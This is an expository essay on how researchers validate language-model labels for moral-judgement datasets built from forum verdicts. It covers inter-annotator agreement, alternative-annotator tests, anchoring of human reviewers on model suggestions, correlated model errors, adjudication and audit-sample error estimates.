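Chen and colleagues also used language models to classify participants' written explanations and the consequences at stake in each dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer. They wanted to know whether a model had checked its conclusion about a forum story and, if so, whether the check was serious.

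| Feature | Human-labelled sample | Agreement among humans | Model compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty, four levels | 200 comments | alpha 0.69 | alpha 0.78 |
| Certainty, two classes | 200 comments | not given | F1 0.92 |
| Type of reasoning, eight kinds | 200 explanations | not given | macro F1 0.69 |
| Whether the writer accepted or rejected what they saw of others' opinions | 150 explanations | not given | macro F1 0.75 to 0.83 |
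| Consequences, such as who was affected | dilemmas, number not given | not given | F1 0.71 to 0.92 |
| Whether a trace contains a check | 100 traces | kappa 0.90 | kappa 0.75 |
| Whether the check is serious | 100 traces | kappa 0.77 | kappa 0.66 |

Reliability seems to fall as the question calls for more interpretation, judging only by rows of the table that share a statistic, since different statistics are not comparable. People agreed with each other more on whether a check was present than on whether it was serious, and the model also agreed with people more on the first question. But with only 100 traces, the margins of error on the model's two kappas are roughly 0.13 and 0.16, so the gap between them could be chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also took the examples in their prompt from the same human-labelled set, so the model's scores are slightly too high if they did not exclude those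 traces from the comparison.

Agreement also depends on the number of categories. In the same study, two people sorted 100 free-form answers from some of the models into the forum's five verdicts. Their kappa was 0.57, and most disagreements were between neighbouring verdicts such as YTA and ESH. On the simpler question of whether the answer blamed the poster, kappa was 0.76. The sample contained a disproportionate number of ambiguous cases, so agreement on ordinary answers was probably higher.

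Some validation figures are not very informative. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had a model divide 100 points among five ethical theories for each step of another model's reasoning about items from Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101. Three people did the same for 30 items each. The researchers compared the scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of points have the same proportions. The average was 0.859, which they call moderate agreement.

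It may be less than that. Suppose the model divides its points 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. A person who gave every theory 20 points without reading the text would have a cosine similarity of

(20 × 100) / (√2000 × √3000) ≈ 0.82.

A person who answered 30, 40, 10, 20 and 0 would reach 0.93 and still disagree about which theory was dominant. This is a serious weakness because the study's main finding is that the dominant theory changed between consecutive steps more than half the time. A better check would be how often the people and the model chose the same dominant theory.

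The same study shows why each feature needs its own validation. Human annotators judged 94.4% of the changes of theory to be logically justified. The model also rated this, and its average score was about 0.19 out of 1. About 17% of cases contained no changes and automatically scored 1, so by the published formula the rest must have averaged close to zero. The model and the annotators seem to have disagreed almost completely on this question.

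### When only models do the labelling

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, had five language models score 847 forum dilemmas and 1,048 Chinese ones from −2 to +2 on each of six moral foundations, then took the median. Agreement between the models (alpha) was about 0.63 overall and 0.72 on care and harm, the foundation they scored most consistently.

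These alphas measure how well the models agree with each other. Models trained on much of the same internet text could easily misread a story in the same way, and their alpha would then be high even though their labels were wrong. A comparison with human labels on the same stories would be much stronger evidence that the models' labels are accurate.

The researchers also found that the "authority" score covered two things. It mostly concerned families in the forum stories and institutions in the Chinese stories. Splitting the score in two consistently improved their predictions. Even perfect agreement among annotators on the original score would not have revealed the problem, since they could all have recognised both a strict father and a strict employer as authorities.

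### Testing a model against people who disagree

When human annotators disagree, no model can match all of them, so it is more useful to ask whether the model annotates as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this question into a statistical test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the rest. Suppose Ann and Ben rate a comment's certainty at 4, Cara rates it at 3, and the model outputs 4. When the test leaves out Cara, the model matches both Ann and Ben and she matches neither, so the model wins. When it leaves out Ann, she and the model both match Ben but not Cara, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

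Over all items, let *ρ*(model) be the share on which the model does at least as well as the person left out, and *ρ*(person) the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

*ρ*(model) > *ρ*(person) − *ε*.

The allowance *ε* reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests at once.

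The results also varied by feature. In one dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, all six models passed on rating a reply's sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the other nine qualities. The researchers note that the difficult qualities often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. Chen and colleagues could run this test on their certainty labels, since they had four annotators and 200 comments.

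Most forum data don't qualify, because the test requires a record of who gave each label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The model passes if the results show that its labels don't lower alpha by more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha).

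One of their 20 datasets was Scruples, where the task was to give the verdict itself. The human alpha was 0.38, so the allowance was 0.1 × (1 − 0.38), or about 0.06. Replacing one human verdict with one from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.45, while using one from Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, lowered it to 0.08. Across all the datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with each model's best prompt.

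A model can raise agreement by giving the most common answer more reliably than people do. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing models. This is desirable if the minority labels are mistakes, but if they come from people who read the comment differently for good reasons, the model scores well by leaving out their judgements.

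In a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed the test when compared with all the annotators together, but only one of them passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. They advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because below 0.1 even a model that answers at random can sometimes pass.

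### When more than one label is reasonable

Annotators may also disagree because they must choose one label when two seem acceptable. For example, a careful reader could label the comment "NTA, though I'd probably have said sorry" as either certain or not certain. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between forced choice, where annotators pick one option, and response sets, where they pick every option they find reasonable.

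They describe forced-choice labels with the formula

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*).

Here *θ* is the share of people who would accept each set of options after careful thought, *E* adds lapses of attention, and *F* describes how people choose when they accept more than one option. *O* is the resulting distribution of labels the researcher sees.

Forced-choice results can mislead. Suppose that 40% of readers think only "certain" fits the comment, 20% think only "not certain" fits, and 40% accept both, with no lapses. If people who accept both pick "certain" three times out of four, the forced-choice result is 40% + 30%, or 70% "certain". A model could produce the same mix of judgements over repeated answers but pick "certain" only one time in four when both fit. Its result would be 40% + 10%, or 50%. The model would appear to misread the comment, although it differs from people only in how it breaks ties.

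Conversely, a model that never accepts both and gives "certain" 70% of the time would match the human figure exactly while disagreeing with many readers about what is reasonable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of this work, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Models chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than models chosen using response sets. For certainty, researchers could collect response sets on a few hundred comments, or add a "could be either" option with clear instructions on when to use it.

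### From features to a verdict

Even if a model reliably extracts the relevant features, a verdict calculated from them can differ from the one people would give directly. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether certain features were present and others whether a rule had been broken, in cases where the features were supposed to determine whether it had. Labels based on the features showed more violations than the direct judgements did.

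The door case shows how this can happen. Suppose the rule is that it is rude to close the door on visitors before they have spoken. Anyone who has read the story would agree that the householder closed the door before the salesperson spoke, so under the rule the householder was rude. But all seven commenters cleared the householder. They may have made an exception for uninvited salespeople, or thought that "Sorry, not interested" was polite enough. Neither consideration is on the list of features, and a longer list would probably still miss considerations that matter in other stories.

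Munir and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to turn four features into a verdict, so the verdict depends on how the language model extracts those features. If the model counts the salesperson's wasted call as intentional harm, the verdict is YTA. The verdict can be wrong even if the model extracts every feature correctly.

More recent work tries to learn the connection from data. Li and colleagues predicted whether a judgement would be harsh or lenient from the scores for each moral foundation, using

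ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ₖ*x*ₖ,

where *P* is the probability of a YTA verdict, *x*ₖ is the story's score on foundation *k*, and *β*ₖ is the weight that the method learns for it. The AUC was 0.77 for English and 0.78 for Chinese. So if one story received YTA and another NTA, the features ranked them correctly a little over three-quarters of the time. They are clearly relevant, but they leave out much of what decides a case. The formula also gives loyalty the same weight in every story, whether the loyalty is to a sick parent or to a friend who is cheating on his wife.

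One of their examples concerns wealthy parents who will not support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when the story and its reasoning were in English, but sided with them when the same story and its reasoning were in Chinese. The researchers found that translation mostly preserved the foundation scores across their stories, so the verdict can change while the features stay much the same.

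Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried structured prompts that varied details such as whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict. The verdicts under these prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. A pipeline that has a model describe a story before judging it might therefore produce different verdicts from one that has the model judge it straight away.

### How extraction errors distort later results

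Extracted features usually feed into a further analysis, such as whether the minority in a thread sounds more certain than the majority. If a classifier recognises a share *s* of the certain comments and wrongly marks a share *f* of the others as certain, the figure it reports is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

where *p* is the true share of certain comments. The difference between two groups then shrinks by a factor of *s* − *f*, provided the classifier makes the same errors in both.

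Chen and colleagues describe a thread about someone who called a friend fat after the friend had called them a twig. A narrow majority blamed the poster, but only 39% of their comments were labelled as certain, compared with 90% of comments from the other side. Labelling errors can distort this gap. For example, if 90% of certain comments were labelled correctly and 20% of uncertain ones were mislabelled as certain, the true figures would be about 27% and 100%, a gap of 73 points instead of 51. Researchers can correct for these errors if they know both error rates from a checked sample.

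Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose that 60% of both YTA and NTA comments are certain, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of these. If YTA comments are angrier and the classifier tends to label angry comments as certain, it might mark 30% of the uncertain YTA comments as certain but only 10% of the uncertain NTA ones. The measured certainty would be 66% for YTA and 58% for NTA. With enough comments, this false difference would be highly significant. An overall alpha or F1 would not reveal it, so researchers who compare verdicts should also report error rates for each verdict.

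Errors in the certainty percentages affect claims about the forum itself, such as how often a minority is more certain than the majority, but they don't undermine the MORALMOMENTS finding that seeing such percentages changes people's judgements.

### When the same models label and are tested

Another kind of bias can arise when a study analyses language models' judgements using features that language models extracted. Li and colleagues used five models to score the moral foundations, and all five were also among the 13 whose judgements they analysed. Suppose one of these models tends to score an adult child's refusal of a parent's request as disloyal, and also tends to blame the child. Its loyalty scores will predict its verdicts well, partly because both come from the same interpretation of the story. The analysis could then overstate how much loyalty affects the model's verdicts.

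The researchers acknowledge the possible circularity and argue that taking the median of five models reduces it. The median should limit the effect of one model's quirks, but not of a tendency that most of the five share. A simple check would be to test whether the features predict the five models' verdicts much better than those of the other eight. If they do, circularity is a likely reason.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva were more careful in one respect, leaving Gemini 2.5 Flash out of the models they tested because they had used it to rewrite the forum stories. But they also say that GPT-4.1-mini sorted the free-form answers into verdicts, and some of those answers came from GPT-4.1, the larger model in the same family. (Elsewhere in the paper they say Gemini did the sorting.) If GPT-4.1's wording is easier for the smaller model to interpret, GPT-4.1 could appear more consistent than the other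 models. Huang and colleagues likewise used an OpenAI model to score the reasoning of GPT-5, another OpenAI model, and of models from Meta and Alibaba.

Using a model from a different company helps, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. Models can also share mistakes with people, and Omar and colleagues point out that their test cannot detect these because it treats human agreement as the standard. When models share a misreading that people don't, which is more common, researchers can have people label a sample of the stories without seeing the models' answers, then repeat the main analysis on those labels.

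## Review in several rounds by people and models

When people label a sample blind and expose a model's misreadings, many dataset builders now correct them in rounds, passing items between people and models and rewriting the instructions as they go. This can remove mistakes and settle what a category means, but it can also produce agreement on questions that people would otherwise answer differently.

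### The procedure step by step

Suppose a team wants to label forum posts by whether the poster lied to anyone. A thorough version of the procedure has seven steps:

| Step | What it starts from | What it can change | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft guidelines | A definition of lying and a few dozen posts | The categories | The first version |
| 2. Independent labels | Guidelines and posts | Nothing yet | Every annotator's label, and their agreement at this point |
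| 3. Model pass | The same posts, with or without the human labels | Which posts get a second look | The model, the prompt and every flag |
| 4. Human revision | Flagged posts | Labels that annotators gave by mistake | Old and new labels, and whether the annotator had seen the model's answer |
| 5. Adjudication | Posts on which annotators still differ | The final label | Who decided and why, and which posts stayed unresolved |
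| 6. Revised guidelines | The reasons from step 5 | Definitions and examples | Each change and the post that prompted it |
| 7. Fresh round | New posts and the new guidelines | Whether the team stops or goes round again | Agreement on the new posts |

The cheating story from Scruples illustrates the later steps. The draft guidelines define lying as saying something you believe to be false. One annotator answers "no lie" because the poster never told the wife anything, while another answers "lie" because the poster's silence deceives her. Neither has misread the post, so the adjudicator has to choose, and adds a rule that silence counts as lying only if somebody has asked. The rule is a little arbitrary, but anyone who reads the guidelines will know what the label means.

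The team needs to test a new rule on new posts, because annotators who have just argued about a post can agree on it even if the rule is badly written. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. If the team later changes a guideline, it can find the affected posts without relabelling everything.

### Two kinds of guideline

The procedure works less well if the question is whether the poster was wrong to keep quiet. An adjudicator could write a rule for that too, but the rule would impose the adjudicator's answer to the moral question.

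*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should choose in advance between a descriptive and a prescriptive paradigm. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own views and the dataset works like a survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, they apply the view set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. A social media company that needs labels in line with its content policy would choose the prescriptive paradigm.

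To show the difference, the researchers divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidelines | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed | 93.7% | 0.78 |
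| Control | As in the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines seem to have made the difference, since the control group, which got the same question with only a short definition, disagreed as much as before. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply the same guidelines in the same way.

Under the prescriptive paradigm, a disagreement means somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and more rounds of review can fix either problem. Under the descriptive paradigm, a disagreement may be what the dataset is supposed to record. Reviewers can still correct slips, for instance by asking the same person again, but not by pressing people to agree.

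Forum verdicts are descriptive because they record the commenters' own opinions. A reviewer can therefore correct a label if a program took a sarcastic "NTA" literally. But if a reviewer chose a verdict on the cheating story, the label would no longer record what the fifteen commenters thought.

A prescriptive moral dataset is also possible. Its guidelines might include the rule that anyone who knows of an affair must tell the betrayed spouse, and annotators would probably agree on most posts. The labels would show what follows from that rule, but they would not be evidence that it is correct or even that anyone believes it. Readers could at least see the rule and argue with it. Röttger and colleagues think the worst option is to leave the choice open, as most builders have done, because the resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard.

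### How adjudicators decide

Nguyen and colleagues published unusually full records of how they named their forum topics. Their program had sorted the posts into 70 clusters. For each cluster, three of the researchers independently proposed a name of one or two words after looking at its top ten keywords and six of its posts. Two of them then compared the names:

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| All three names identical | 17 |
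| Different wording for the same idea | 41 |
| Different names, settled by discussion | 9 |
| No agreement even after discussion | 3 |

Merging clusters with the same name left 47 topics, and the three unresolved clusters went into a category called "other". Before discussion, the researchers agreed on 24% of clusters, or 83% if different wordings of the same topic count as agreement. The higher figure relies on some generous decisions. "Race" and "racism" are close enough, but Nguyen and colleagues also counted "babies" and "pregnancy" as different wordings of the same topic, even though a quarrel about a crying baby on a plane, for example, isn't about pregnancy.

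They then tested the names on 285 crowd workers. Each worker read 20 posts and ticked any of four suggested topics, or "none of the above". On new posts, workers ticked at least one of the program's top two topics 81.9% of the time. People may accept a suggestion because it looks plausible, so the researchers ran the survey again with two random topics in place of the program's third and fourth choices. Workers ticked at least one of the top two topics 88.4% of the time but each random topic only about 8% of the time, which shows they were not ticking whatever appeared on the screen.

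Other fields offer good examples of how to report adjudication. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of cancer patients' records, accounts for all 500 of its items from one hospital. Annotators agreed on 326, adjudication settled 143, and the researchers excluded 31. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a paper about software agents, adjudicators looked at 110 differences and changed 17 of the original annotations.

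Adjudicators can disagree too. In *A corpus of preposition supersenses in English web reviews* (2016), two experts shared the adjudication, so both independently labelled the same sample. This showed how often the final label would have depended on which expert handled the sentence. The same check would be especially useful for moral cases, where a second adjudicator might well decide the cheating story the other way.

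A fixed rule avoids this problem but can introduce a bias. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) had two people judge whether models' replies fully complied with a request for a moral verdict. When the two disagreed, the reply was counted as full compliance. Anyone can reproduce that rule, but every disagreement raises the count of fully compliant replies.

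### Acceptance rules

Instead of settling disagreements, a team can discard the items that cause them. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this for a study of which parts of a language model respond to moral content. They needed pairs of phrases that differ in one respect. "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground" differ morally, while greeting or avoiding the host of a party is a matter of etiquette. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category the researchers had intended. A pair stayed in the dataset only if it met all of these conditions:

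- At least two thirds of the annotators chose the intended better version.
- At least two thirds saw the intended kind of standard (moral, some other norm, or none).
- The median moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the rest.
- Every annotator answered the deciding questions, and fewer than half flagged the pair as unclear.

With five annotators, a two-thirds threshold requires at least four. Of the 242 pairs, 227 passed. The other 15 failed because too few annotators identified the intended kind of standard, and none failed because people disagreed about which version was better. Too few pairs about a person's own interests passed to meet that category's minimum, so the same annotators rated 17 more pairs from a reserve.

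Liga and colleagues fixed the rule before they collected any ratings, so they could not relax it later to keep a pair they liked. They were also stricter than they had been with 262 earlier pairs. Three Claude models had labelled those pairs, and an author had reviewed flagged items and a sample of 30.

Even a strict rule lets some doubtful items through. If a share *p* of all possible annotators would see the intended standard, the chance that at least four out of five do so is

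5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This probability is 92% when *p* is 0.9, 53% when it is 0.7 and 19% when it is 0.5, so a pair that only half of people consider moral would sometimes meet this condition, though the median rating might still exclude it. ETHICS used a similar four-out-of-five rule for its justice and deontology examples. If any four matching answers on either side are enough, an example on which people are evenly divided passes 38% of the time.

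### When one model writes and grades

*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) relied much more on a model. GPT-4o wrote over 2,500 dilemmas, each with six actions meant to represent six moral foundations. The researchers turned their writing rules into 20 questions, and GPT-4o scored every dilemma on them. They kept 1,079 that combined high scores with a good balance of foundations. One author then graded 10% of the dilemmas by hand and agreed with the model's annotations in over 92% of cases.

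That figure is not corrected for chance. If GPT-4o labelled 95% of dilemmas as following a rule and the author labelled 97% that way, their labels would match about 92% of the time by chance.

The researchers acknowledge that using one model to write and annotate the data may introduce that model's biases. They also report that care appears in 1,068 of the final scenarios, but loyalty in only 821 and sanctity in 803. The other models they tested on the dilemmas rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. That may reflect those models' values, but it could also come partly from weak loyalty and sanctity options that GPT-4o wrote and then approved.

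### Screening people against a model

A model can also check the annotators. In *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026), students linked phrases in car adverts to the manufacturer's list of features for that car. A Gemini model did the same task and agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.68 and 0.64, on different samples). The researchers then scored each of the 44 annotator accounts against the model.

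The researchers' preregistered rule flagged an account only if its labels agreed poorly with both the model's and other people's. It flagged nobody, because few people had labelled the same records. The researchers still removed two accounts that met only the first condition, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23 against the model, and replaced those accounts' 30 records with the model's answers.

This departed from the plan, but it was reasonable because the annotations could be factually right or wrong. When the researchers read the records, they saw that one of the removed annotators had made clearly wrong links, connecting "Alarm" to a 12-volt power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel.

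The same screening would be hard to justify for moral judgements, because it could replace the sincere answers of someone who thinks even kind lies are wrong with those of a model that labels such lies acceptable. It would be fairer to ask people factual questions about the story, such as who lied to whom, and exclude those who answer incorrectly.

### Reviewers who follow the model

Annotators who see the model's answer before forming their own tend to adopt it, an effect known as anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers marked the themes in 200 quotations from community discussions about Covid-19. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

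| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's proposed themes that the workers also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's average F1, scored against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotations with the theme "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question. The failure rate on comprehension checks did not change significantly, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

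The rise in F1 is misleading whether or not the assisted labels were worse, because GPT-4 had helped to produce the labels it was scored against. The experiment doesn't show that they were worse. Workers in a separate trial without suggestions had often disagreed, and some people may have overlooked themes that the model found. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) gives an example from another task, where a model identified "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a clue that the speaker was a vegetarian and annotators missed it.

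In some checks, people see the label by design. For *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), two annotators rated how reasonable the assigned values were for 290 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, and the average rating was above 4 out of 5. In the cheating story, "loyalty" and "honesty" would both deserve a high rating, so a high average does not mean that another person would have picked the same value.

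Annotators reject some labels in such checks. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, asked two people whether a model's labels for replies to Reddit questions were correct. One accepted 51% of the labels for whether a reply was relevant to the question, and the other accepted 73%. These checks can find bad labels but cannot replace independent labelling.

Review designs can reduce anchoring in several ways. *WhoSaidIt* revealed the model's output only after annotators had given their own answers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which deals with historical documents, shows reviewers two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion to accept or reject.

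In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) also collected a human answer first. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable an action was in the situation shown in a picture. If a rating differed from a model's by a point or more, the software prompted the annotator to confirm it, but the model could not overwrite the annotator's rating.

The process is still biased because annotators have to reconsider only the answers that differ from the model's. Annotators with unusual views therefore have to reconsider repeatedly, and no one is prompted to rethink an answer that matches the model's by accident.

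### Errors that people and models share

A model pass that flags disagreements cannot find mistakes that the model also makes. Suppose annotators and a model each mislabel 100 of 1,000 comments as certain or not certain, and a perfect reviewer corrects every comment on which they differ:

| Errors in common | Comments to review | Errors left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as expected by chance | 180 | 10 |
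| 60 | 80 | 60 |

The dataset with more shared errors has fewer disagreements, so it looks cleaner before the review and is six times worse after it.

Adding more models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. If the errors of *n* equally good judges have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as precise as that of

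*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half. Using a different type of model may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two types and found that they agreed with each other more than with the human labels, although disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the gap.

Another option is to check for contradictions, since a model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error produces no contradiction if the models make it consistently.

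The car study shows why it helps to be able to check models' judgements against an outside source. Two further models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed 1,445 of the links between adverts and features. They rejected about 22 and 33 of them respectively, including the same 17. If their decisions had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been less than one. Checking the adverts showed that all 17 links were wrong, so the overlap didn't come from a shared misreading. In one case, "Speed Limiter" had been linked to cruise control. If two models both rejected the NTA label in the door case, a reviewer could check how the commenters had voted, but no document would show whether the householder was rude.

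### Agreement before and after discussion

Discussion nearly always raises agreement, so readers can't interpret an agreement figure without knowing whether researchers calculated it before or after annotators discussed their labels. In *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019), one measure of agreement about where tweets expressed a sentiment rose from about 31% to 62% after an adjudication step. The lower figure is a better guide to how much new annotators would agree using the same guidelines, because the higher one partly measures how well the original annotators settled their differences.

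*Beyond the Keyword* (2026), about anxiety in Arabic social media posts, sets a good example. Two annotators labelled 1,000 posts without seeing each other's answers or a model's, and the paper reports their first-round kappa of 0.378. It also shows that much of the disagreement involved a category for posts that fitted nowhere else. Excluding that category left 513 posts, on which kappa was 0.514. The paper uses the higher figure to diagnose the disagreement, not to represent the dataset's reliability. *KathaTrace* (2026), a dataset of illustrated stories with morals, likewise reports agreement on the morals before adjudication.

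Discussion may help annotators even on moral questions. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset of moral sentiment in hate speech, treats annotation as interpretation that people should work out together. An annotator might realise that they had never considered the wife's side of the cheating story, but they might also give in to a more confident colleague. In the MORALMOMENTS experiment, people weakened their verdicts after seeing others' votes without any arguments. If researchers keep the labels from before and after discussion, along with people's reasons for changing them, others can later judge which happened.

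### What happens to the contested items

Deleting contested items can make an unchanged model look much better. Suppose 700 of 1,000 stories are clear and 300 are contested, and a model matches the majority label on 95% of the clear stories and 60% of the contested ones. It scores 84.5% on the whole set and 95% once the contested stories are deleted.

Removing an item is reasonable if it is broken, for example because the post leaves out who did what. It can also be reasonable if the items are only tools for testing something else. Liga and colleagues needed clear examples of moral and non-moral contrasts, and they don't present their 227 pairs as a sample of moral life. But if the builders of a moral judgement benchmark remove every story on which thoughtful people disagree, its users may conclude that a model can handle moral questions when it has faced only the easy ones.

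Ayad and Mitra instead looked for divided cases, choosing forum posts in which no verdict had more than 60% of the votes. They also required a normalised entropy above 0.6, where 0 means everyone gave the same verdict and 1 means all verdicts were equally common. If the measure covers all four verdicts, a story split evenly between NTA and YTA scores only 0.5 and is excluded. GPT-4.1 Mini then wrote 690 new queries based on 23 of the selected posts. Two people checked 100 of these queries and found that 85% met all the criteria, which included being divisive. No forum has voted on the new queries, however, so the judgement that they are divisive rests on two people's impressions.

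It is usually better to keep contested items and mark them. Russo and colleagues gave each story in the Moral Dilemma Dataset a consensus level, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. Park and colleagues kept moral ratings even when annotators differed widely. They excluded items from only one of their three tasks, when all three annotators disagreed about whether the rating was based on the text, the picture or both. Researchers can still filter for the clear cases and report scores on the contested ones separately.

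## Estimating the error of a large dataset from a checked sample

Several rounds of review are practical for a few hundred items, but not for all 626,714 judgements in Scruples. Dataset builders can instead have people check a random subset, called an audit sample, and use the results to estimate how many errors the whole dataset contains.

### What a random sample can show

In *LLM_annotate*, Rosenbusch (2026) had a language model list what the characters in *The Simpsons Movie* do and which traits their actions show. In a check of 100 random annotations, 95 were completely correct.

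This is informative about the annotations nobody checked, because a bad dataset rarely produces a good random sample. If 20% of the annotations were wrong, a random 100 would contain five or fewer errors only about once in 50,000 tries. Error rates closer to 5% are harder to rule out, so the result is a range. A common formula, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives the range as

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

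where *p̂* is the share of correct items in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true share. For 95 correct out of 100, the interval is 89% to 98%, the same range that Rosenbusch reports.

The usual formula for the margin of error doesn't include the size of the dataset. Pawar and colleagues had two people check the topic labels of 250 posts from a collection of 376,000, and one of them accepted 87.6%. If the 250 posts are treated as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval is 83% to 91%, and it would be almost the same for a collection of 10,000 posts. The sample does need to be random, because the first 250 posts in a file might all come from the same month.

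A dataset can contain errors even if a checked sample has none. If 1% of labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1%. More generally, after *n* checks without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*.

A team can also work out in advance how many items to check. To estimate an error rate *e* to within a margin *m*, it needs about

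*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *m*².

For an error rate of about 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 items. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many.

These calculations assume that the checkers are always right. If 3% of labels are wrong and a checker misjudges 2% of items at random, the measured error rate will be about 4.9%. Having two people check the same items independently would show how large this problem is.

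### The audit of Scruples

Lourie and colleagues annotated a sample of 625 posts and 625 comments by hand. They first tested the filter that removes unsuitable material, measuring its precision (the share of kept items that were suitable) and recall (the share of suitable items that were kept). Precision was 1.00 and recall 0.99 for posts, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 for comments. The filter therefore let in very little unsuitable material but discarded about one in twenty suitable comments.

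They then compared the verdicts that the program extracted with those that people read in the same comments:

| Verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| NTA | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| ESH | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| NAH | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| INFO | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The program's average F1 was 0.92, and it scored 1.00 on whether a post described something that had happened or something the poster was considering. But only about 274 of the 625 posts were suitable for the dataset, so even if the program made no errors on those posts, about 1% of these labels in the full dataset could be wrong.

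The errors hardly affect the dataset's overall mix of verdicts. Multiplying each verdict's count by its precision removes the false matches, and dividing by its recall adds back the missed ones. After this correction, NTA stays at about 54% of judgements, YTA falls from 29.8% to 28.3%, and NAH rises from 8.9% to 9.8%.

Individual stories are more vulnerable to error. The program found and correctly read about 92% of verdicts. If its errors are independent, it would get every verdict right in about 51% of stories with eight verdicts (0.92⁸), and the rest would have at least one verdict missing or misread. Such errors rarely change the majority label when opinion is lopsided, but the cheating story split 8–7, so misreading one NTA as YTA would reverse its label.

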